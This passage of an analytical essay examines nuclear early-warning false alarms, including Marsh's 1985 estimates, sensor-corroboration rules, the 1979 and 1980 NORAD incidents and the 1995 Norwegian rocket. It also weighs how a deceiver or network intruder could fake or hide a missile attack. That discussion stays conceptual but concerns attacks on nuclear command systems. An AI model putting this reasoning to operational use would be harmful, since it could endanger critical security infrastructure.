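Estimates of accidental agreement depend heavily on what counts as a false alarm. For *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a 1985 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh used seven years of figures that NORAD supplied on its conferences. She excluded nearly 18,000 routine missile display conferences that NORAD listed for the same period.

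| Year | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh attributed the steep rise in the first column to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling a conference, not to a decline in the system. She counted only the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and used a rate of one a year, slightly above the average in her table.

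She then asked how often two such alarms would overlap for long enough to cause a mistaken launch. If an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the United States needs three minutes to launch its own, the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of this is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. At one alarm a year, the average wait for an overlap is 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, which leave a window of nine minutes, the average wait is about 58,400 years.

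Marsh regarded these as minimum waiting times because her calculation allowed both alarms to come from the same kind of sensor, although a real confirmation would need two kinds, and ignored the requirement that both show roughly the same launch and impact points. But she assumed that the alarms were independent. She noted that sabotage would raise the probability but didn't say by how much. She still concluded that a president who waited for two kinds of sensor could be "virtually assured" of responding correctly, which her figures support only for accidents.

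Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey had used a broader definition of a false alarm in a simulation the year before. According to Marsh, they counted missile display conferences as false alarms and assumed that war would follow if an alarm took too long to resolve. Marsh objected that their definition did not match NORAD's, and that NORAD tracks and records even the test launches it knows about in advance.

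Her objection is reasonable, but the choice of definition matters a great deal because the number of overlaps rises with the square of the number of alarms. Applied to the 255 possible-threat conferences of 1983, Marsh's method gives about three overlapping pairs a year. Most of those pairs would presumably have been unrelated events that nobody would have mistaken for a confirmed attack. The true rate of accidental agreement is probably much closer to Marsh's figure, but nobody can find it just by counting conferences.

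Later models tried to allow for the circumstances of an alarm. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster. They treated an unresolved display conference during a crisis between the United States and Russia as seriously as a threat assessment conference. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) took a similar approach earlier, in *Accidental Nuclear War*. This seems more realistic than using one definition at all times. Like Marsh, however, Barrett and colleagues represented alarms with Poisson processes. In their simplest form, these assume that events arrive at random and independently of one another, which would not hold for false alarms timed by a deceiver.

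The historical record is too short to show how often false confirmations happen. By Marsh's account, nobody confirmed a threat in any of the six cases, but seven years without a false confirmation would be likely whether the system fails once in 50 years or once in 20,000. She also wrote that the sensor sites showed no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, which cannot be right, because one of the alarms began at a sensor site, when the radar at Mount Hebo registered a falling object as a missile.

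### Moorestown, 1962

An earlier false alarm came closer to accidental agreement. In October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told a national command post that a nuclear attack seemed to be under way. According to *Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-Building Measures* (Saalman, Saveleva Dovgal and Su, 2023), a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba was running when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the coincidence confused the operators. Overlapping radars should have confirmed or refuted the report, but they were not operating.

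This account comes second-hand from a list of nuclear mishaps published in 1998. The simulated missile and the real object both appeared at a single radar site, so the incident did not involve agreement between two kinds of sensor. But it shows how evidence from two sources can seem to fit together when neither source is an attack. The operators also had more reason than usual to believe what they saw, because Americans feared a launch from Cuba that month. In Bayesian terms, the crisis had raised the prior probability of attack.

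Two pieces of evidence can also agree because one has caused the other. An article from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a false alarm that leads one country to raise the readiness of its forces while it checks the information. The other country detects this and takes precautions of its own, which seem to confirm the original alarm. Every sensor after the first could be working correctly. These precautions would not satisfy a rule that requires both infrared and radar detection of missiles, but they might still persuade leaders. To start this sequence, a deceiver would have to supply only the first false report.

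### The cost of requiring agreement

A rule that requires more agreement will also fail to confirm more real attacks. If two sensors each detect 95 per cent of attacks, both will detect the same attack about 90 per cent of the time, so requiring both roughly doubles the share of attacks that go unconfirmed.

Turner compared three rules for a set of three independent warning systems. He assumed each system detected 95 per cent of attacks and gave two false warnings a year. The last two columns of the table, which follow from the rules themselves, show how many systems a deceiver would have to defeat.

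| Systems that must agree | Real attacks detected | False warnings | To cause a false alarm, fool | To prevent a warning, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.99% | Six a year | One | Three |
| Two of three | 99.27% | One in 4,200 years | Two | Two |
| Three of three | 85.74% | One in hundreds of millions of years | Three | One |

If all sensors must agree, a deceiver trying to provoke a launch with a false alarm has to fool every one of them, but a deceiver trying to hide an attack has to defeat only one. Requiring two out of three to agree balances these dangers. Turner thought it the best of the three rules on other grounds, but acknowledged that his preference was sensitive to his many assumptions, including independence.

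He also found that fewer real warnings are lost if a system that only has to corroborate another's warning uses a lower threshold, such as eight apparent launches where the first system needs 11. The three-of-three rule then detects 99.6 per cent of attacks and still gives a false warning only once in 24,000 years. This arrangement is attractive if errors are accidental, but less so against a deceiver, who can trigger the corroborating systems with a smaller fake.

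People who work on nuclear detonation sensors call the result of requiring too much agreement "the silent sensor syndrome." Frank Nuño, a US naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed government research on the sensors, describe it in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*. If each sensor can report a detonation independently, adding sensors makes a report more likely. If the ground software waits for several sensors to agree, a report of the same explosion becomes less likely, and the government has to buy more sensors to compensate. Nuño and Standley blame this partly on a conflict of interest, because companies that supply the equipment sometimes also help decide how much of it the system needs.

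Nuño and Standley give no figures, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is in practice. Their complaint is about the sensors that detect explosions, but the same arithmetic applies to missile warning. A missed explosion could be especially serious for a country whose launch order waits for confirmed detonations. They also suggest that an adversary could convince operators that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite, which would not require defeating any sensor.

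Waiting for agreement also takes time. Turner gave the example of a system that provides 20 minutes' warning but needs confirmation from a second system that provides only ten. Improving the first to 25 minutes would gain nothing, because confirmation would still come ten minutes before impact. For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, Marsh estimated that the second kind of sensor would confirm the launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after it occurred. After she allowed for the conferences and for carrying out a launch order, the President had two and a half minutes to decide in the best case and none in the worst. An attacker could therefore benefit from delaying one sensor's report by only a few minutes.

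Even if one American sensor were silenced, a report from a single remaining sensor could still start a conference. But the President would receive a report in which NORAD had low confidence, and Marsh thought any president would be reluctant to retaliate on that basis.

In a crisis, losing a sensor might make a warning system more likely to report an attack. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 2013 paper quotes an account in which a high-confidence assessment during a crisis would need "positive indication from only one tactical sensor system". By the same account, losing a sensor to presumed hostile action would count as a positive indication of attack. If those rules still apply, an attacker who disables a sensor to hide a strike risks setting off the alarm. Someone who wants to cause a false alarm might need to fool only one sensor, or disable one in a way that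 looks hostile.

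## What would it take to fake an attack in front of satellites and radars?

A deceiver outside the warning network would have to imitate most of a missile's flight to produce matching infrared and radar detections. The satellites would need to detect a plume, and minutes later the radars would need to detect an object where that plume had been heading. Either signal alone is much easier to produce, and accidents have produced each. Producing both in the right sequence is so hard that launching a real rocket may be the easiest method.

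### What a convincing fake would need

A deceiver would first have to imitate the movement of a missile's plume. Forden and colleagues explain that the older American satellites scanned the Earth repeatedly, and that the system compared each bright point with the scans just before and after. A rising missile moves between scans, while most natural sources stay roughly in place, so the system could remove sources that did not move. The system would probably remove a stationary fire, however brightly it burned.

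A second satellite makes an attack harder to fake. Forden and colleagues believe the Soviet false alarm of 1983 occurred because the sun, some high clouds and the satellite happened to line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Such a reflection is visible only from certain directions. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same American missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one of the two would always be free of reflections. Light aimed at only one satellite would likewise not be visible to the other. Both would see a source that shone in all directions, but their two lines of sight would show where it was, and a source near the ground would not pass for a missile. To pass for one, the source would have to climb and accelerate for several minutes, which would require more or less a real rocket.

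The radar evidence has to match the infrared evidence. Once its engines stop, a missile coasts on a path that depends almost entirely on its speed and direction at that moment, so the plume shows roughly when and where the missile should rise above a radar's horizon. A deceiver could launch a real object to match, but it would have to travel at several kilometres per second. Transmitting false echoes would cost less. But each radar measures distance and direction from its own site, so signals that look like a missile to one radar will not usually look like the same missile to another. The deceiver would need a separate false track for every radar that should detect the attack, and all the tracks would have to agree.

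Podvig told Russia Matters (*The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia*, 2020) that the Russian system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. So a deceiver who wanted to provoke a launch would probably have to repeat the whole sequence for many missiles, each with a plume and a track that fit the others.

Each requirement lowers the chance that the deception will succeed. If, for illustration, a deceiver had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, the chance of meeting all five would be only about one in three. A skilled deceiver might do better, because someone who understands the missile well enough to fake its plume probably understands its radar track too. But partial success can hurt the deceiver, since a plume with no radar track gives the victim a reason to suspect an error or a trick.

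NATO doctrine sets similar conditions for military deception. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) summarizes them: a deception must be credible to the enemy, consistent with everything else the enemy can observe, and open to confirmation by the enemy's own sensors in the time available. Under NATO doctrine, the deceiver must also be able to check whether the enemy believes the deception. That would be very difficult against a nuclear warning network, whose reactions are mostly secret. Rehearsing the fake attack in view of the satellites would also give the victim a recording of it.

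SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's threat catalogue, describes decoys intended to do much of this. They imitate both a missile's radar echo and its heat, and the attacker coordinates their timing and paths to make them more plausible. The normal detection and tracking system then processes the false signals and treats them as true "until later discrimination overturns them", so the defender may eventually discover the fake. Aerospace cites no real event in the entry and labels its risk scores "notional".

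### Deceptions on record

The best-known wartime deceptions had much lower standards to meet. In the Second World War, Allied planners persuaded Germany to expect the invasion of France in the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. On the night before the landings, bombers flew a repeating pattern over the Channel and dropped strips of metal foil, while small boats below carried reflectors. These were meant to make German coastal radars show fleets approaching the wrong beaches, and German forces in the Pas-de-Calais seem to have reported one of the false fleets as real. The feints deceived one kind of sensor, radar, and darkness made it hard for lookouts to check by eye. They also reinforced what the Germans already believed, which NATO doctrine considers easier than changing a belief.

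Missile decoys are closer to the nuclear case. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) recounts that when defences against ballistic missiles appeared, the missiles' operators responded with multiple warheads and "penetration aids", devices that help warheads get past a defence. With no air in space to slow it down, a light decoy can travel alongside a heavy warhead. A decoy might have to fool both radar and infrared sensors, but states keep most of what they know about decoy performance secret, so it is unclear how many kinds of sensor any decoy has fooled. These decoys ride on a real missile, whose plume the warning satellites detect, so they can mislead a defender about which objects are warheads but do not fake the launch.

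According to Ryan and Singer, Russia sends dozens of decoy drones into Ukraine almost every night to overwhelm the air defences and confuse commanders about the real targets. It is again unclear how many kinds of sensor these drones deceive. In one sense they may deceive none, because a decoy drone is a real aircraft, and a radar and a camera that detect it are both correct. But the defender can't tell from either reading whether the drone is worth shooting down.

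Ukraine has also used simpler tricks. Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, its drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of soldiers' voices. This trick targeted only the Russian troops' hearing. In 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and destroyed about a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready* (Singer, 2025) cites this operation as evidence that militaries can still trick enemies who have modern sensors, although it involved hiding a real attack rather than faking one.

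Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that China's forces are learning to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. This would deceive three kinds of sensor at once, but they describe training, not a demonstrated success. Disguising a vehicle is also easier than faking a missile attack, because the vehicle is already there and only its appearance has to change.

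### Why a real rocket needs no disguise

A real rocket meets the physical requirements without deceiving any sensors. Its engines produce a plume that climbs and accelerates, every satellite with a view of it can detect the heat, and radars at different sites will measure the same path because they are tracking the same object. If the rocket flies far and high enough, it can satisfy dual phenomenology.

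The two-sensor rule can confirm that an object is flying on a certain path, but not whether it carries a nuclear warhead, who ordered the launch or why. A missile test, a scientific experiment and the first shot of a nuclear war can look alike in the first few minutes, so leaders have to tell them apart using other information, such as advance notices, the state of relations between the countries and the number of launches.

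As a rocket flies, radars can predict more precisely where it will land, and it becomes less threatening if it is going to fall in the sea or on the launching country's own territory. To keep the alarm going, a deceiver would have to send the rocket towards the victim. That would be a missile attack in every respect except the warhead, and few governments could expect the victim to treat it as a trick afterwards.

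A third party would also need to launch from somewhere the victim associates with its rival, because the satellites would show roughly where the rocket had started. The open ocean would hide the attacker best, since the location does not identify the submarine's owner, but only a few countries can fire long-range missiles from submarines. The method is therefore simple in principle but available mainly to states that could also carry out a real attack.

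### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The research rocket that alarmed Russia on 25 January 1995 shows how closely an innocent launch can resemble a weapon. It was a four-stage Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and it was configured differently from the rockets scientists usually launched from the site. Its first two stages fell away before they were high enough for the Russian radars to detect. In the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, each part the radars could detect after that had a counterpart in the flight of a Trident missile.

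| What the radars could detect | What it was | What it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| A leading object under power | The fourth stage | A Trident during its second-stage flight |
| An object trailing behind | The burned-out third stage | A Trident's discarded first stage |
| A piece coming away | The nose cone | A Trident's nose cone |

The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. This made a single missile more alarming, because a nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded the radars and hidden a larger attack. According to Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, Norway had sent a notice several days earlier, but it apparently did not reach the right people, or they did not read it.

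According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and a general on duty decided to send the alert to the highest levels. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear suitcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his defence minister and generals. Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes and ended the alert when it was near its highest point.

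Writers disagree about how dangerous this was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" in a 1999 book quoted by Russia Matters. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control analyst, wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost started by mistake, and that he believed senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch. Wright is less dramatic but also considers the incident serious. He thinks a few minutes is too little time to sort out confusing data, and that the outcome could have been much worse if relations had been tense.

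Podvig rated the danger at about three out of ten. He thought it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and found it plausible that officials staged the suitcase scene for him the next day. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, thought the alarm had activated the suitcase, but wrote that the alert level returned to normal within minutes and that the alert reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases.

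Several people had reasons to make the incident sound worse than it was. A day after the launch, NATO's Willy Claes suggested that some in Moscow might be exaggerating the scare "for internal political reasons", according to AFP's *Secretary General of NATO Says Moscow Might be Exaggerating Norwegian Rocket Launch* (1995). The Russian newspaper Kommersant argued that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons while the war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's military reputation. Another newspaper, Izvestia, later suggested that the warning forces had used the incident to show their usefulness and delay a reorganization. Early news coverage also made the incident sound worse. La Nación's *Cómo un inocente cohete meteorológico noruego* says the Russian agency Interfax was quoted as saying that Russia had shot down a missile, and took about an hour to correct the report.

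Much of the dispute depends on what Russia would have done if the alarm had continued. Wright assumes Russia would have launched before American warheads could destroy its missiles, so a mistaken belief in Moscow could have led directly to war. Podvig thinks the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory, which the rocket could never have caused. His account is more detailed, and it makes a near-launch seem unlikely, but it relies partly on conversations with unnamed people. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out that officials have never disclosed the details of the incident. The suitcase story remains uncertain whichever account is right.

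In PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, Sokov also concluded from the incident that Russia did not have a system that would launch missiles automatically on warning of an attack. The incident is fairly good evidence against a system that is always switched on, but much weaker evidence against one that officials would activate only in a crisis.

The alarm seems to have come from radar alone, so a corroboration rule that also required infrared detection would probably not have confirmed an attack. The rule could have confirmed one if the same rocket had risen from a place that the satellites covered.

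### Does AI favour the deceiver?

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI will help those who hide or mislead more than those who search. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that a military has detailed data on its own forces and can use AI to design decoys and false signals around them, while its enemy has to work with noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. They call an automated planner for such deception a "fog of war machine". They also note that the technique then used to make deepfakes could generate realistic sensor signatures of important military targets.

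The other half of their argument is about the software that combines reports from many sensors to track many targets. In 2019 such software worked fairly well in quiet conditions but got worse quickly as noise and clutter increased. It relies on approximations and built-in assumptions, and a deceiver who understood them could exploit them.

Geist developed the case in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin reviewed. The same sensor data can fit many situations. More data rule some of these out, but the computing needed to find the right one can grow faster than the computing available. A government also needs a theory of which reports to distrust. It cannot get that theory from the reports alone, because the data used to test it might be false too. This second problem applies to a corroboration rule.

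Lin admires the book but sees two limits to its argument about computing. The argument holds for the worst case, but commanders may mostly face easier ones. Programs can also find approximate answers with far less computing if their designers have made sound assumptions about the problem. Others expect AI to favour the searcher. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who have suggested that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

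Neither side in that debate is mainly discussing false missile launches. Geist focuses on submarines and mobile launchers, which try to hide among heavy clutter. A missile launch is bright, and the missile's motion follows well-understood physics. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that detecting fakes depends on having real examples, and they expect adversaries to withhold them. Examples of missile launches are harder to withhold, because a country has to fly its missiles to test them, and other countries' satellites can record the flights. The deceiver's advantage in knowledge also helps a state imitating its own missiles more than a third party imitating another country's.

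AI could still help a deceiver work out what each satellite and radar should detect, and when. But someone would have to physically produce the heat and the radar echoes, unless they could enter false data after the sensors. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) discusses "machine-to-machine deception", in which AI corrupts an enemy's picture of a conflict. This seems a more natural use of AI than physically imitating a missile attack.

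If Geist is right about hiding, better deception could even make a false warning less dangerous. It would help submarines and mobile missiles survive, which would give leaders time to wait, as Schelling wanted. Geist and Blumenthal are less optimistic about the overall effect, because states that know they are missing something are likely to feel insecure.

### Which deceptions remain implausible

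Faking a large missile attack without rockets or access to the warning network is the least plausible physical deception. It would require many moving heat sources that looked like missiles from several angles, followed by matching tracks at several radar sites. No documented deception comes close to this. A state with the money and skill to attempt it would probably have easier ways to achieve almost any aim.

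Briefly fooling one satellite or one radar is much more plausible. It would not satisfy the two-sensor rule, but it could still start a conference of senior officers, as the Mount Hebo radar's error did in 1979.

Decoys could also make a small real attack look larger. Satellites would detect a plume from each missile, but one missile can carry several warheads, so operators would not necessarily be suspicious if radars tracked many more objects than there had been plumes. Leaders could then badly overestimate the size of an attack that the sensors had correctly confirmed.

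## Could an intruder put false data into the warning network instead?

An intruder inside the warning network could fake a missile report without producing any heat or radar echoes. Satellites and radars detect missiles in different ways, but their findings reach a commander as messages, which a computer can fabricate. How hard it is to inject false data therefore depends less on the physics of missiles than on how many separate parts of the network the intruder has to control.

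### Where the reports meet

Warning data pass through several stages. A satellite's ground station turns a bright point into a report of a possible missile. A correlation centre compares reports from different sensors to work out which describe the same missile. Communications computers then forward the results over data links to other command posts, where staff see them on displays.

False data can imitate more the later they enter this chain. False data in a satellite ground station can look like infrared reports, but the radars will still show nothing. At the correlation centre or beyond it, one false entry can include both a satellite report and a matching radar track. Anyone relying on the resulting display would see two sensors agree when neither had detected anything. A common node therefore matters more than any single sensor. An intruder there could also delete real reports from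 both kinds.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the 84 computers NORAD used at the time, which had more than ten million software instructions. One segment handled the messages to and from every outside sensor and command post, and the auditors called it "the single most critical element" of the system. It had two computers, one processing live data and the other running as a backup. A backup protects against a breakdown, but not against false data that both computers would accept.

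The newer system that Hayes analysed also has a communications processor that receives sensor reports and distributes the combined results. Sending each report by two paths protects against a lost message, but if someone alters the report before the paths divide, both copies will be false.

Every warning system needs some common node, because somebody has to compare the reports. But several command posts can each make the comparison, as the main American ones could in 1980 for submarine-launched missiles. Two false alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, showed how valuable it was for command posts to receive data directly from the sensors.

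### November 1979: a consistent false attack

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. It looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). Other command posts were seeing the same attack, so it did not seem to be a local fault.

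*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report explaining the incident to President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began alerting other commands and verifying the warning. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

In less than a minute, officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who also had direct sensor data, noticed signs that did not fit a real mass attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the infrared satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected nothing. The satellites, their links and the radars were all working. By Brown's account, officials judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alert.

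This raw-data check worked because the false data had entered the system downstream of the sensors. The check also depended on knowing that the sensors were working, because a satellite that shows no launches is evidence against an attack only if it would have detected one.

The check was too slow to prevent some reactions. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighter aircraft took off. So did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, without the President or the Defense Secretary on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

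Other evidence is less reassuring than Brown's report. The National Security Archive has since reported that NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, and it conflicts with what NORAD officers told Senator Hart, that they had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start. Both Brown and NORAD had an interest in showing that the safeguards had worked.

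The best-known story about the alarm comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director. Gates wrote that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and reported that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the President when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. If this is accurate, the news that the sensors had detected nothing took much longer to reach the White House than to reach the command posts. But Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and may have mixed up two incidents, because one of the alarms of June 1980 also came in the early hours.

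Nobody established how the simulated attack reached the live display. According to the National Security Archive, it came from software that NORAD was using to test its new computers, and newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. In a March 1980 letter held by the Archive, NORAD's commander reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the failure, and he could not say whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. If investigators with full access to the equipment could not find the cause of an accident in four months, a president could hardly expect to learn within minutes whether an intruder had caused a warning.

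### June 1980: numbers that made no sense

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command indicated that submarines had launched two missiles at the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. The staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon it showed a launch of intercontinental missiles. After another interval, the Pentagon's command centre received a warning of missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong:

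- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The faulty circuit was in equipment that turned NORAD's findings into messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the errors varied from one post to another. NORAD's staff could not see what the other posts received.

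After the alarm, NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon kept a voice line open between them. NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned on 6 June. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although its direct sensor displays still showed no attack.

Officials blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. But in July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the statement. Brown warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. He relied on what he called "human safeguards" to prevent any irreversible action.

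Hart and Goldwater agreed that the human part of the system had worked, and denied that the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war. But GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views are defensible, because starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering an attack. Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" after staff had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed false data. An adversary could exploit such confusion by causing a false alarm, even if nobody believed it.

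NORAD then added software to trace each message through its preparation, a display of what it was sending, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. It also stopped using blank warnings to test its lines and added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from a message's contents and used to detect changes in transit.

These changes work better against accidents than against an intruder. A failing chip that alters a message will almost certainly leave it with the wrong check number. If an intruder alters the data before the system calculates the number, the false message will pass the check.

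### Would the raw-data check survive an intruder?

An intruder who wanted to cause alarm would try to produce something like the false attack of November 1979, which followed a realistic pattern and appeared at several command posts. Two of the three clues from June 1980 would then be missing, so the staff would have to rely on the raw-data check.

That check is weaker when the false data come from a sensor site. After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that a repeat was impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the network as real, each time from a sensor's own equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of Pentagon memos, describes both cases.

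The first involved a new coastal radar that was not yet in service. Engineers were testing it with simulated missiles. The first two tests went well, but in the third, the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. A general was watching the test there, and the staff recognized the error immediately.

The next day, a satellite ground station in Australia transmitted test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position. According to one memo, the operator in Australia was at fault, but according to another, the cause was an incorrect order from the United States. All the users had received 72 hours' notice, and a voice line connected them during the test, so they quickly understood what had happened. No military forces reacted in either case.

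| Incident | Where the false data entered | What a direct check of that sensor would show | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | NORAD's warning display | No attack | Direct sensor data |
| 5 March 1980 | A radar's computer | Probably the false missile | Knowledge that the radar was under test |
| 6 March 1980 | A satellite ground station | Probably the false data | Advance notice and a voice line |
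| June 1980 | NORAD's outgoing messages | No attack | Direct sensor data, illogical numbers and disagreement between posts |

In the March incidents, people recognized the false data mainly because they knew about the tests, but an intruder would give no notice. If a command post checked its direct feed from a compromised sensor, it would probably see the same false missile as NORAD.

The other sensors would still contradict the false report. To make infrared and radar agree, an intruder would need to fake matching data from the satellite ground stations and from every radar that should detect the missiles. A physical deceiver faces the same coordination problem but also needs rockets. The intruder's task becomes easier if the sites share software or a maintenance team, because a single intrusion might then affect several of them.

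Calling the sensor sites helps only if the people there can see something the intruder hasn't altered. A radar crew looking at a falsified display would confirm the attack in good faith. Crews who can examine the signals at an earlier stage of processing, or who know that their equipment has been behaving oddly, can provide better evidence.

An intruder could also target the voice lines. Cutting them would prevent the check, and losing contact with a radar during an apparent attack might make the attack seem more real. Impersonating a colleague in a live conversation would be harder, especially if the staff at both ends knew each other, but voice-cloning software has made it more plausible.

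The raw-data check is therefore strong evidence against a false entry at one common node, but much weaker evidence against an intruder who has reached several sensor sites. In 1980 the check was also weaker for intercontinental missiles than for missiles from submarines, because the other command posts received no direct data from the northern radars. They could check a false radar track only against satellite data or by asking NORAD or the radar sites.

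### What is known about deliberate intrusion

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of an intruder giving operators false readings. Analysts who examined its code found that the worm recorded data from Iranian centrifuges during normal operation, then replayed the data to the monitoring equipment while it damaged the machines. An operator who compared several readings would have found that they agreed, because they all came from the same normal period.

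The nearest equivalent to Stuxnet in a warning network would be an intrusion that hides a real attack by showing an empty sky. Inventing an attack is harder, because the false reports have to change every few seconds and match what every sensor should detect. Stuxnet's operators also had months to mislead engineers about machines that kept breaking, whereas a false missile attack has to persuade senior leaders within minutes. Stuxnet showed that a state can falsify readings inside a closely guarded nuclear plant, but a uranium plant does not have several command posts that each receive data directly, as a warning network does.

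The evidence about Syria in 2007 is much weaker. Israel has acknowledged bombing the suspected nuclear site but has not published details of how its aircraft got past the air defences. Lindsay, citing a trade magazine's blog, writes that the Israelis "reportedly" used cyber operations to disable the defences. The reports that Futter relayed went further, describing Israeli operators manipulating what the Syrian radars showed. The difference matters because operators may notice a failed screen but have less reason to question one that seems to be working. Ordinary radar jamming could also explain why the defences did not react, so Syria is a plausible but unconfirmed example of false data injection against air defences.

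Lindsay mentions two other cases that concern nuclear forces more directly. One is a press report that the United States may have remotely manipulated data inside North Korea's missile systems. The other is Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare with information operations to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage, and in one account it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". As Lindsay describes them, neither case involved showing a false attack on a warning display, but they suggest that major powers have considered their rivals' nuclear command systems legitimate targets.

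Official American studies have been pessimistic about keeping a determined state out of military computers. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer quote a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board wrote that the country could not count on its most important computer systems to work under attack from a skilled opponent with ample resources. It found no technical approach that could protect the Defense Department comprehensively. That year, the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate he was "very concerned" about a possible cyberattack on nuclear command and control.

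In 2017 the board recommended stronger protection against cyberattack for a "thin line" of important nuclear and conventional strike systems. Protecting these weapons would make retaliation more reliable but would not by itself make the warning more trustworthy.

The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review gave a more confident assessment, describing the American NC3 system as "assured and effective". It also acknowledged that work was under way on authentication (checking that a message comes from its supposed sender) and data integrity (checking that no one has altered it). Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that such an assurance could at best describe the system at a single moment. They are right that a secure network can become insecure as attackers improve. But the findings they quote cover military computers or NC3 in general, and none describes an intruder creating a false missile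 attack. These findings are good reasons to plan for an intrusion, though they don't show how likely one is to succeed.

### Isolation, old equipment and modernisation

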